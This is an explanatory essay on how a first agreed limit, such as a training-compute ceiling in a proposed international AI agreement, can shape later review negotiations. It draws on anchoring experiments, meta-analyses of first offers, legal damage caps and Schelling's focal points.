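# How a First Agreed Limit Shapes Later Negotiations, and What This Means for AI Thresholds

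## What a first limit is and how it could affect later rounds

A first limit is the first number or line that parties formally agree not to cross, or above which they accept duties such as reporting. For example, a group of governments might agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and that they will review the agreement in three years. At the review, the delegations will have new evidence and perhaps new instructions from home, but they will also have an existing number to keep or change. People disagree about how much the old number shapes the new one, and in which direction.

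Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft sets the limit at 10^24 operations, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, and requires a review conference every three years. They acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses. The draft is still a useful example because it is specific enough to trace how its limit could affect a second negotiation. Before AI, governments agreed on numerical limits for warships, nuclear tests and whale catches, and later renegotiated them.

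### What the number counts

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, as the model processes data. This takes arithmetic, mostly additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, and each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is the total for the whole training process. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. The two differ as the distance a car has covered differs from its speed. In their worked example, one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 5,300 of these chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. With 53 chips, reaching the same total would take about two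 years.

The exponent gives the number of zeros, so each step up multiplies the figure by ten. That is why a ceiling of 10^25 is stricter than a ceiling of 10^26. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations breaks the 10^25 ceiling and respects the 10^26 one, while no run does the reverse. (A minimum wage works the other way round and gets stricter as the number rises.)

Two agreements that both use the figure 10^24 can differ in strictness if they count computation differently. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because, as of 2024, later adjustments took comparatively little computation. Scher and colleagues count any process that changes a model's parameters and add a separate limit of 10^23 for training after the main run, mainly to cover models that existed before the agreement.

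Governments would limit training computation because models that take more of it tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the finished system can do, but they hold that nobody can confidently predict this in advance. The limit is therefore a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as researchers find better training methods. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. That is a factor of 27 over three years, so if the trend held, a model at the 10^24 limit at the second meeting would be as capable as a model of 2.7 × 10^25 was at the signing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper, also says that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated,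 although it favours compute limits. Scher and colleagues try to slow the decline in the computation needed by also banning much of the research into better training methods.

### Rounds, ceilings and triggers

A round is one of a series of negotiations in which the parties set, keep or change the limit. A landlord and a tenant who discuss the rent every January hold one round a year.

A ceiling forbids going above a number, as a speed limit does. A trigger threshold is a number above which duties begin. For example, a resident whose income passes a certain amount must file a tax return but may still earn more. The draft by Scher and colleagues has one of each. Its ceiling is the 10^24 figure, which some models had already exceeded when the draft was written, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Its trigger threshold is 10^22, which sixteen high-end AI chips reach in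 about a week. Above it, a developer must report the run beforehand and obtain approval. The thresholds governments have so far written into AI rules, such as 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a former US executive order, are trigger thresholds.

Tightening makes a limit stricter, as when a town lowers a street's speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour, and loosening makes it less strict. For a compute threshold of either kind, tightening means lowering the number, so that more training runs fall under the ban or the duties. It is not obvious that the second round should tighten the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower the number. They also give reasons to raise it, since models above the threshold may turn out to pose little risk, and cheaper computing may bring many small developers under rules that governments designed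 for a few large ones.

### Two expectations about the second round

One expectation is that the first number limits how far later rounds can move. If that number is 10^24, delegations would argue about small departures from it, and a proposal for 10^22, which might have had a fair hearing before any limit existed, would look extreme. Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) gives this expectation some support. Schelling observed that precedent influences negotiations far beyond its logical importance or legal force, and that one strike settlement often sets a pattern that later negotiators follow almost by default. He saw a similar pull toward the status quo ante, the state of affairs before the dispute. He based these remarks about real negotiations on general observation and a few examples, and he acknowledged that outcomes sometimes resemble each other because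 the circumstances are similar.

The rival expectation is that the first number becomes the baseline from which the parties tighten. On this view, the hard part of the first round is agreeing on whether to have a limit at all, how to count, and who may inspect. Once the parties have settled these matters, changing the number is comparatively easy. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* takes a similar approach, proposing international thresholds on training computation "with a procedure to lower these over time". Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body may test the models that developers train within the limits. The results inform whether the thresholds need revision, so negotiators in the second round would have information that was unavailable in the first.

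The limits set in successive rounds do not show which expectation is right, because nobody can observe what the same parties would have chosen in the second round if the first limit had been different or absent. Suppose that the second round lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23. Someone who expected the first limit to serve as a baseline can point to the tightening. But if the computation needed for a given capability had meanwhile fallen 27-fold, the new ceiling would allow more capable models than the old one did on the day it was signed. A government that could have obtained 10^22 with no earlier figure to argue against would have good reason to say that the first limit held it back. The same difficulty arises when a limit stays unchanged for decades. The parties may be stuck with it, or it may simply suit them.

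This is a reason to look at mechanisms as well as outcomes. An old number can affect later talks because it biases judgment, because it leads the parties to expect the same result, or because it applies by law if the talks fail.

### How an old number biases judgment

Nobody knows how much training computation is safe, so delegates who have to name an amount are estimating. This makes them open to anchors, which are numbers that pull later judgments or offers toward themselves, whether or not they are informative. The asking price of a used car affects what a buyer thinks the car is worth, even when the buyer suspects that the seller made it up. An adviser at the second meeting may likewise start from 10^24 and may not adjust far enough.

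The anchor moves advisers' recommendations toward it, so it loosens the limit proposed by someone who would otherwise have recommended 10^22 and tightens the limit proposed by someone who would have recommended 10^26. A low first number could therefore help efforts to tighten limits, at least among people who would have preferred no strict limit.

The old number can also become a reference point, the level against which a party counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. An employee usually compares a pay offer with last year's pay. Reference points matter most in combination with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. She would mind a pay cut of $100 a month more than she would enjoy a raise of $100. A developer that trains models at 8 × 10^23 operations, just under the ceiling, would count lowering the ceiling to 10^23 as a loss. A government that has come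 to rely on the ceiling for its safety would count raising it to 10^25 as a loss. If both give losses extra weight, each resists the change it dislikes harder than the other pushes for it, and the number tends to stay where it is.

### How an old number coordinates expectations

An old number can influence negotiators even if they all judge the risks without bias, because each also has to guess what the others will accept while the others are guessing about them. A focal point is an outcome that stands out, so that each party expects the others to expect it. Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a place to meet. Each looks for a spot so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both.

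Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains the idea using game theory. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Many situations have several equilibria, and logic alone does not select one. Anything in the players' shared culture or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and once they all expect it, each does best by playing their part in it.

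At a second meeting, both sides might prefer any ceiling between 10^23 and 10^24 to a breakdown of the talks. Each side would then accept almost any value in that range if it had to, and each knows this about the other. The old ceiling stands out from the rest of the range because everyone present knows it and knows that the others do. A delegation that refuses to move past it can give a reason, which is harder to do at 6 × 10^23. A round figure such as 10^23 also stands out, as would a number lower than the old ceiling that an expert panel had published.

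### How an old number applies by law

The fallback, which game theorists also call the threat point, is what applies if the parties fail to agree in the current round. If a landlord and a tenant cannot settle on a new rent and the lease continues, the old rent is the fallback. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council decides by consensus, so if it cannot agree on a change, the threshold stays at 10^24. The head of the technical body may change the threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

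This matters even if negotiators have no psychological biases. A purely rational government would still compare each proposal with the existing limit of 10^24 and veto any it liked less. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but the rule also makes them harder to tighten. The old limit is the fallback only because the drafters gave the agreement unlimited duration. If it expired after three years, the fallback would be no limit at all, and a government that badly wanted some limit might accept a weak one to avoid that.

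### When the three operate together

All three can operate in the same meeting, and they may push in different directions. Suppose that after three years of tests, without the influence of the existing 10^24 limit, one government's experts would recommend a ceiling of 10^22 and another's would recommend 10^23. Both governments prefer 10^23 to 10^24, so the fallback does not prevent a tighter limit. The anchor may still weaken the result, because experts who start from 10^24 could recommend 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 instead. Expectations could then settle on 10^23 as the next round number, or on no change at all. If the second government were instead content with 10^24, the law would become the obstacle, because that government could veto any reduction, no matter how many other delegations expected one.

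The wording of the first agreement can reverse the legal effect. Suppose the governments had included a schedule that lowers the ceiling by a factor of three each year unless the council decides otherwise by consensus. By the second meeting, the ceiling would be about 3.7 × 10^22. Developers might still measure their losses from the original 10^24 and lobby to restore it, but a single objecting government could no longer hold the ceiling there. Its veto could only block a decision to halt the reductions.

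## Anchoring: how opening offers, legal caps and past prices pull later numbers

Psychologists first demonstrated anchoring with numbers that carried no information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. When participants then estimated the percentage, those who had seen 10 answered 25 percent and those who had seen 65 answered 45 percent. The 20-point difference between the estimates was more than a third of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

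Relying on a treaty limit can be sensible, because the number was not chosen at random. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, make this point about house prices. A buyer who starts from the list price is usually acting reasonably, because that price often reflects something about the house's value. The buyer errs by moving too little from it, or by starting from an irrelevant price, such as the median in another city. Likewise, a delegate who takes 10^24 seriously because experts chose it three years earlier may be learning from them. The delegate errs only by giving the figure more weight than the experts' reasons justify. Those reasons may be weak, since Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

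### Why people stay close to the first number

Tversky and Kahneman appear to have favoured the explanation that people adjust too little. On this account, a person starts at the anchor, moves away from it step by step, and stops at the first value that seems plausible, perhaps to save mental effort. That value is at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. Suppose an adviser would have recommended a limit of 10^22 operations if the 10^24 limit had never existed, but now starts from 10^24 and covers only half the distance. The adviser would reach 10^23 if thinking in powers of ten, but about 5 × 10^23, a limit about five times as high, if thinking in numbers of operations.

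The other main account is selective accessibility. To decide whether the true value could equal the anchor, people look for evidence that it does, and this evidence is still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate. A buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 thinks of features that would justify the price, such as the spacious backyard and the oak floors, and then finds a figure near $750,000 reasonable. An experiment by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, which Orr and Guthrie describe, suggests that the content of the question matters as well as the number. Strack and Mussweiler asked participants whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and the figure influenced later estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width.

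Selective accessibility also fits some findings that insufficient adjustment explains poorly. According to Orr and Guthrie, paying people for accurate answers has mostly failed to reduce anchoring, and anchoring can occur in tasks that require no adjustment. If this account is right, opening a review conference with the question "Is 10^24 still appropriate?" would bring to mind the reasons for 10^24. Orr and Guthrie recommend that negotiators list reasons the anchor might be wrong. They report that this helps somewhat, while warning people about anchoring or having them concentrate harder does little.

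### What the pooled experiments on first offers found

In bargaining research, the anchor is usually the first offer. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 374 effects, or measured comparisons, from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they could not quietly adapt it to the results.

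They report most results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. Hedges' g is the more familiar Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size. For example, if sale prices for the same model of used car have a standard deviation of $1,000, a g of 0.42 in favour of sellers who name the first price would mean that they get about $420 more, on average, than sellers who let the buyer start.

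Petrowsky and colleagues also use the correlation r to relate the size of the first offer to the final price. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the final price rises with the first offer in an exact straight line. The square of r gives the share of the variation in prices that a straight-line relationship with first offers accounts for, so their r of 0.62 corresponds to 38 percent. The table below gives this correlation as g so that all the rows use the same scale. A positive g means a better result for the side that made the offer.

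| Comparison | Effects | Average g (95% interval) | g after corrections for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value obtained by first movers against second movers | 80 | 0.42 (0.20 to 0.65) | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Size of first offer and value obtained (r = 0.62) | 53 | 1.56 (1.19 to 1.92) | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Value obtained with ambitious against moderate first offers | 187 | 1.14 (0.73 to 1.55) | 0.32 to 0.56 |
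| Likelihood of a deal after an ambitious first offer | 13 | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | no bias found |
| Recipients' satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | 41 | −0.40 (−0.53 to −0.26) | −0.34 |

Petrowsky and colleagues convert these figures into numbers of negotiators. Out of every 100, 60 would benefit from moving first and 75 from opening ambitiously. But with an ambitious opening, 60 would also face a higher risk of ending with no deal, and 59 would leave the other side feeling worse.

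The last column of the table matters because journals publish striking results more readily than null results, which inflates the averages. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods of detecting this publication bias. For the advantage of moving first, three of the four corrected estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relationship between the size of the first offer and the final price held up much better. This result is more relevant to treaties, because an existing limit is already known to all parties and gives none of them the advantage of moving first. Still, a correlation can arise without anchoring, since the seller of a better car will both ask for more and get more. The comparison of ambitious with moderate offers avoids this problem because the experimenters chose the offers, but the average effect depends on how far apart they set them. On the pattern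 that Petrowsky and colleagues found, opening offers of $1,100 and $1,000 would produce a g of about 0.45, and a wider gap would produce a larger one.

Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, rejected any lower bid and asked for a higher one, until the buyer had made four bids or met the opening price. In the other, 1,069 participants negotiated several aspects of the sale of a café. In both experiments, higher openings led buyers to bid more, but also to think a breakdown was more likely and to view their relationship with the seller less favorably.

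Each step up in the seller's opening raised the buyers' final bids by 0.50 standard deviations in the plant negotiation but by only 0.38 in the café negotiation. The meta-analysis shows a similar pattern in the value that negotiators obtained, with an average g of 1.17 when they bargained over one issue, 0.35 for two issues and 0.71 for three or more. The two-issue figure comes from only five studies, so the dip may be due to chance. Effects were also smaller when the parties could trade concessions on issues that mattered more to one of them than to the other (0.68 against 1.12), although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Petrowsky and colleagues had expected that moving first might backfire in complex negotiations, but on average it did not.

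The experiments did less to explain why first offers work. Buyers who were angry or found the seller unpleasant tended to be more pessimistic about a deal, while those who saw the seller as powerful tended to bid more, mainly in the plant negotiation. Buyers also answered questions designed to detect insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility. Those who reported more of either bid more, as the two accounts predict, but higher openings led buyers to report less of both. Petrowsky and colleagues speculate that a buyer facing an opening of $36 million moves further from it, in dollars, than a buyer facing $26 million, and so feels that the adjustment was ample even when it was not. They add that buyers angry at an extreme price may not have dwelt on the plant's merits. People may be poor at judging how much an anchor influenced them, in which case a delegation's sincere belief that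 the old limit did not influence it would be weak evidence.

An earlier meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie covered 16 articles and 19 outcomes, all from simulated negotiations, and found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening number and the result. They interpret this as a rise of about fifty cents in the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer. This holds only if opening offers and final prices vary by about the same amount, because a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one changes with the other. The squared correlation is about 0.25, against 0.38 for Petrowsky and colleagues, who criticised the earlier work for its small number of effects and for leaving out failed negotiations.

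Orr and Guthrie asked whether information and experience weaken the effect. The correlation was 0.54 when negotiators had little information besides the anchor, and 0.38 when they also knew something about the other side's position, such as its costs or alternatives, though the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap. For experienced negotiators they report 0.37. This figure is doubtful, because their table labels only two samples as experienced, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, and any average of those would be at least 0.39. Other experiments they describe suggest that professionals remain susceptible. German criminal judges who read the same rape case imposed sentences averaging less than 19 months when the prosecutor had demanded two months, and nearly 30 months when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months.

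### Legal caps as anchors

A legal cap resembles an existing limit more closely than an opponent's first offer does, because the cap predates the dispute and allows any amount below it. The best-studied caps limit damages, the money a court orders one party to pay another. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish the defendant. *Damage Caps and Settlement* (Babcock and Pogarsky, 1999) counts at least 30 US states that had passed caps on damages since 1970.

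Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999), in *Anchoring in the Courtroom*, gave mock jurors the case of a plaintiff who contracted HIV from a blood transfusion and sued the company that supplied the blood. They varied only the legal cap on punitive damages. Orr and Guthrie report the following average awards.

| Cap on punitive damages | Punitive award | Compensatory award |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $83,100 | $1,435,000 |
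| $5 million | $2,991,935 | $2,133,750 |
| $50 million | $15 million | $7,642,417 |
| No cap | $5,038,833 | $5,431,724 |

The low punitive award under the $100,000 cap proves little about anchoring, since the law allowed nothing higher. The compensatory awards are better evidence, because they rose with the cap even though it did not apply to them. Jurors who learned of the $50 million cap awarded about three times as much in punitive damages as jurors who faced no cap, which suggests that a maximum far above what people would otherwise have chosen can raise their numbers. If negotiators react in the same way, a first compute ceiling of 10^26 could make a proposal of 10^25 seem restrained, even to delegates who would have thought it high before any ceiling existed.

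Other experiments with mock jurors partly agree. A thesis that used a similar HIV case, *The Effects of Punitive Damage Limitations and Split-Recovery Statutes on Mock Jurors' Damage Awards*, also found that punitive awards rose with the cap. Its jurors awarded more under a $5 million cap than without a cap, whereas Robbennolt and Studebaker's jurors awarded less. Whether a given cap pulls awards up or down presumably depends on what the jurors would have awarded without it. It is less certain whether punitive caps also affect compensatory awards. *The Effects of Limiting Punitive Damage Awards* found that punitive caps did not raise compensatory awards compared with having no cap. Compensatory awards did rise when jurors could not award punitive damages at all, perhaps because jurors who still wanted to punish the defendant had no other way to do so.

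In an experiment by Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, which Orr and Guthrie describe, insurance professionals advised an insurer on settling a claim after a minor road accident. Some learned that the policy covered up to $150,000 and others that it covered up to $500,000. The limit constrained nobody, since none of them recommended paying the full amount, but the average maximum payment they recommended was $51,111 with the lower limit and $79,352 with the higher one. The medians were closer, at $50,000 and $60,000, so a few large recommendations account for part of the gap. A second anchoring experiment with insurers, in the same paper, found no statistically significant effect.

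The cap experiments discussed so far concern a single person's judgment. A negotiation needs two sides to agree, and an anchor that moves one side more than the other can prevent a deal. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, sets out the standard condition for settlement, from a model by the economist Steven Shavell. Let P be the award that the plaintiff expects at trial, D the award that the defendant expects to pay, and C their combined legal costs for a trial. Settling avoids those costs, so both sides can gain from it as long as P − D is less than C. Suppose that the plaintiff expects $320,000, the defendant expects $280,000, and a trial would cost them $100,000 in total. The $40,000 gap is smaller than the costs, so both can gain from settling. If a high cap then leads the plaintiff to expect $450,000 and the defendant $300,000, the gap grows to $150,000,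 and no settlement would look better than a trial to both sides.

In *Damage Caps, Motivated Anchoring, and Bargaining Impasse* (2001), Pogarsky and Babcock had 462 students negotiate in pairs over a personal injury lawsuit. A cap of $1 million, much more than the claim was worth, reduced the share of pairs that settled. The plaintiffs' estimates of the likely award moved toward the cap much more than the defendants' did. Pogarsky and Babcock call this motivated anchoring, meaning that people give more weight to a number that suits them. In earlier experiments, a relatively low cap held down both sides' judgments, and more pairs settled.

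This suggests that the level of a first AI limit might affect both how easily the parties reach agreement later and what limit they agree on. A government whose companies want to train larger models has a motive to cite a generous ceiling as evidence that large training runs are acceptable, while a government that fears such models has a motive to dismiss it. A strict ceiling gives the first government less support for its argument. But in a lawsuit, the cap binds the court that imposes the award. A treaty negotiation doesn't end in a trial, so the comparison applies only to how each side forms its expectations.

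### Past prices at art auctions

Art auctions are a useful test of anchoring outside the laboratory because past sale prices are public and experienced buyers spend their own money. But the results are hard to interpret. A painting that sold for a high price ten years ago may do so again because buyers anchor on the old price, or because it is a good painting.

Beggs and Graddy (2009), in *Anchoring Effects*, separate anchoring from quality by assuming that a painting's quality, including what buyers can see and researchers cannot measure, stays the same between two sales. Suppose two equally good paintings come up for sale on the same day, one last sold in a boom and the other in a slump. The boom price was higher for reasons unrelated to the painting, so if that painting now fetches more, quality cannot be the reason. Beggs and Graddy found that earlier prices influenced both the sale prices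 and the valuations that experts gave before the sale. They attribute this to anchoring by buyers, with sellers and auctioneers either expecting the buyers to anchor or anchoring themselves. The experts' valuations are the closest parallel to a scientific panel advising a review conference. Beggs and Graddy contrast their data with an earlier experiment outside a real market, in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale varied the list price they showed to estate agents and found that the agents' valuations moved with it.

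Graddy, Loewenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical evidence of anchoring and loss aversion from art auctions*, confirmed the finding with a large dataset. They also found that anchoring matters more for works that owners resell quickly, while the effect of loss aversion grows the longer the owner has held the painting. If the same pattern holds for limits, an old number would distort estimates most when reviews follow each other closely. After a longer interval, estimates would depend on it less, but a party that had profited from it would be more reluctant to give it up.

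### What changes between a price and a treaty

Making the first offer can be a disadvantage when only one side knows what something is worth. In one experiment from *When your anchor sinks your boat* (Maaravi and Levy, 2017), 43 pairs of students negotiated a fee for a taxi in Namibia to wait two hours. The driver knew that the going rate was about $1.50 an hour, but the foreign passenger did not. The pairs settled at $49.50 on average when the passenger opened and $11.36 when the driver did. Each side did better when the other went first, because the uninformed passenger opened high and the informed driver opened low.

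This limits the advice to move first, but the first offer still had a strong pull on the outcome. Across those pairs, the correlation between the first offer and the settlement was 0.93. If negotiators know little when they set a first limit, it could pull later talks just as strongly toward a level that nobody would choose with better information. Maaravi and Levy also predict, but did not test, that moving first is an advantage when neither side knows the value. That case is probably closer to the situation of governments choosing a compute limit.

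Almost none of this research resembles diplomacy. Of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, 357 came from one-time interactions and 366 from written scenarios, laboratories or classroom exercises. Unlike students bargaining over the price of a plant, diplomats often meet again years later and need their governments to approve the result. Treaties also cover inspections, exemptions and penalties as well as the number, and a first offer has less influence when negotiators bargain over more issues. The drawbacks of an aggressive opening offer may not carry over either. Recipients got angry at an ambitious offer from an opponent, but a government has little reason to be insulted by a limit it signed itself, though it might well take offence at a proposal to cut that limit a hundredfold.

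The other difference is information. If Orr and Guthrie are right that a number loses some of its pull when negotiators know more, the old limit should matter less at a second meeting that has test results to discuss. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, those results would come mainly from models trained below the ceiling, and would help delegates judge whether to lower it. Delegates would know much less about models above the ceiling, apart from the few that already existed when the parties signed, so they may rely more on the old number when considering whether to raise it.

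## Focal points: why negotiators settle on numbers that stand out

A delegate unaffected by anchoring may be certain that 10^22 is the right compute limit and still sign a treaty at 10^24, because she has to guess what the others will accept. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that when all sides are guessing like this, numbers that stand out have an advantage over numbers that are merely sensible.

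An experiment that the economist Robert Sugden helped run shows that people answer differently when they try to match someone else's answer. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), many participants asked to name any year gave their year of birth. When participants earned money for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, most chose 1990, the year of the experiment.

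### Why a range of good deals is a problem

Schelling had described the difficulty four years before the book, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In an example adapted from his, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, so none of those prices is secure. As Schelling wrote, "There is no resting place." At $18,000, the buyer knows that the seller would take $17,900 rather than lose the sale, and the seller knows that the buyer would pay $18,100.

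The party that finally concedes does so because it thinks the other will not. But whether the other holds firm depends on what it expects from the first party, so the reasoning is circular. In the essay, Schelling looked for tactics that would break the circle. A buyer who has bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 can truthfully tell the seller that a higher price would cost him too much. A government can do something similar by stirring up public opinion until conceding would do it too much political damage.

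Schelling argued that when neither side has bound itself to a position, the two sides' expectations still have to converge, and that they do so at a point that differs in kind from its neighbours. A party that has demanded 60 percent and falls back to 50 can plausibly stop there. If it falls back to 49, the other side will assume that it will keep conceding. The 50 need not be fair, and the party defending it may have no better argument than "If not here, where?"

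The division of Sudan's oil money fits this account. The southern rebels wanted 60 percent of the revenue from southern wells for a southern administration, and the government in Khartoum wanted to keep 90 percent. The halfway point between these demands would have given the south 35 percent, but in 2004 the two sides agreed on half each. Other parts of the peace deal, or the state of the war, may also have helped the south, so the case doesn't prove the theory.

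### Heads or tails for unequal prizes

Schelling tested the idea informally on people he knew or could recruit. In one game, two players each name heads or tails without communicating, and they win only if they match.

| | B names heads | B names tails |
|---|---|---|
| A names heads | A gets $3, B gets $2 | nothing for either |
| A names tails | nothing for either | A gets $2, B gets $3 |

Both ways of matching are equilibria, since a player who switches alone gets nothing. The players can't choose between them on payoffs alone, because each gives one player a dollar more than the other. If each player tossed a coin, they would match half the time and earn $1.25 each on average.

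In Schelling's sample, 16 of the 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B's, although matching on heads paid the B's less than matching on tails. Heads was still the better choice for a B, who would earn $1.45 on average against these A's by naming heads and $0.82 by naming tails.

Schelling wrote that the players did substantially better than chance, which is generous. If every A had played every B, 58 percent of the pairs would have matched. The A's would have averaged $1.66 and the B's $1.25. Since both sides would have averaged $1.25 by tossing coins, all the gain from the convention went to the side it favoured. In an earlier version of the game, where a match paid both players the same, 36 of 42 people chose heads, enough for about three quarters of pairs to match. Even in Schelling's own figures, a one-dollar conflict of interest noticeably reduced matching.

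Another of Schelling's games has the same prizes but begins with a status quo. One player receives a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. The first may erase the X, and the second may add one. They win only if exactly one X remains, in which case its holder gets $3 and the other player gets $2. Of the players with an X, 18 of 22 left it alone, and 14 of 19 players with a blank sheet left it blank. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than change. These choices would produce a match in 65 percent of pairings, slightly more than in heads or tails, though the samples are too small to draw much from the difference.

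A player who gets nothing under a convention may still have good reason to respect it, as a game in Myerson's notes on Schelling shows. Two people meet over a piece of property. Someone who claims it unopposed gains 9, two rival claimants lose 1 each, and anyone who defers gets nothing. Once both regard one of them as the owner, the other does best to defer, since a challenger would lose 1. Without an accepted owner, in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each claims nine times out of ten and averages zero. The convention therefore gives the owner a large gain and leaves the other player no worse off. A government that dislikes an old treaty limit may be in the deferring player's position if it expects everyone else to insist on that limit.

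### How an irrelevant number becomes a candidate

Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in a crude division, such as equal shares, shares proportional to a common quantity like national income, or the shares "agreed on in some previous but logically irrelevant negotiation". Negotiators can settle on a number that is not a good answer to their current question, as long as each side expects the other to think of it. An old limit can be such a number even when the reasons behind it no longer hold, and governments that accepted it in writing cannot easily call it absurd.

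Schelling gave examples of simple formulas that spread or were chosen over others. Several Middle Eastern oil agreements converged on a 50–50 split within a few years after the Second World War. Governments considered many formulas for each country's contribution to a postwar relief agency and settled on 1 percent of gross national product. Schelling conceded that the United States had also wanted this formula, and he was unsure whether that strengthened or weakened his example. A powerful government may get its way partly by making its preferred number the prominent one.

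The information negotiators are given also affects which number stands out to them. In another of Schelling's games, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax without communicating. Although their incomes had no logical bearing on how to divide the sum, 12 of 16 players chose the split proportional to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the problem, most players split the tax equally. He concluded that much of a negotiator's skill lies in framing the problem before formal talks begin. A delegation that wants to keep a 10^24 limit would therefore want the conference papers to present every option as a change from 10^24. One that wants to abandon the limit might ask for several ways of measuring computation, so that no single figure stands out.

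Third parties can supply a rival number. Schelling had players divide $16 between someone who had lost it and someone who had found it, after a respected mediator had suggested $11 and $5. All fifteen players wrote down the mediator's figures. An expert panel's recommended limit could have the same effect at a review conference, but probably not if the panel published a wide range.

### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

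Schelling developed the theory partly to explain how enemies limit a war while they are fighting it. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely without any negotiated agreement. They could have observed a more permissive rule, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, but they might then have disagreed about where and how much gas was allowed, a question that does not arise under a rule of "no gas". Similarly, Schelling thought that the United States could convincingly limit its help to the French in Indochina to equipment. Once it had sent some ground troops, it could not easily have shown that it would send no more.

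Schelling applied the argument to nuclear weapons with a thought experiment. Several people separately write down a rule limiting the use of nuclear weapons, and they win a prize if all the rules are identical. He predicted that many people would choose the same rule only if it was simple, such as no use at all, though he did not run the experiment. Agreeing on a limit was becoming harder because weapons were becoming available in a continuous range of sizes, and no particular size stood out as the place to draw a line.

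On this view, such a limit has authority because each side expects the other to observe it. Breaking the limit damages that expectation, and the parties may have no other obvious limit to agree on. Schelling thought that if Western troops crossed the Soviet border, Moscow would have no reason to believe that they would stop at any particular point beyond it. He also warned that a country could not use nuclear weapons in one war and then count on both sides' restraint in the next, because the first use would permanently discredit the tradition of not using them.

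Compute resembles weapon size in this respect. Nothing physical changes at 10^24 operations, and the figure stands out mainly because people count in powers of ten. If one signatory openly trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and suffered no consequences, the others would have little reason to expect everyone to stop at 3 × 10^24. A ban on training anything larger than the largest existing model, or a halt to all new training, might work better because people can recognise either limit without a number.

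Schelling's argument about "some" mostly concerns limits that nobody negotiates or enforces. In his example, white residents leave a neighbourhood because they expect others to leave, so no mixed proportion is stable. He suggests that housing quotas are attempts to hold a proportion in the middle through explicit agreement and enforcement. A treaty with inspectors can likewise hold an arbitrary number. The number's arbitrariness becomes dangerous when enforcement fails or the parties reopen the question.

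### Keeping the number or jumping to another

If this reasoning is right, a limit should stay still in later rounds, sometimes for a long time, and then move a long way in one step. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 and a government proposes 9 × 10^23. A government that trains large models loses little by accepting such a small change. But it will then struggle to justify refusing 8 × 10^23, and the proposer cannot easily explain why 9 × 10^23 is better than 9.5 × 10^23. Both can more easily defend a prominent figure, such as the old limit or the next power of ten. The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union set in 1974 and never lowered, looks like the first half of this pattern.

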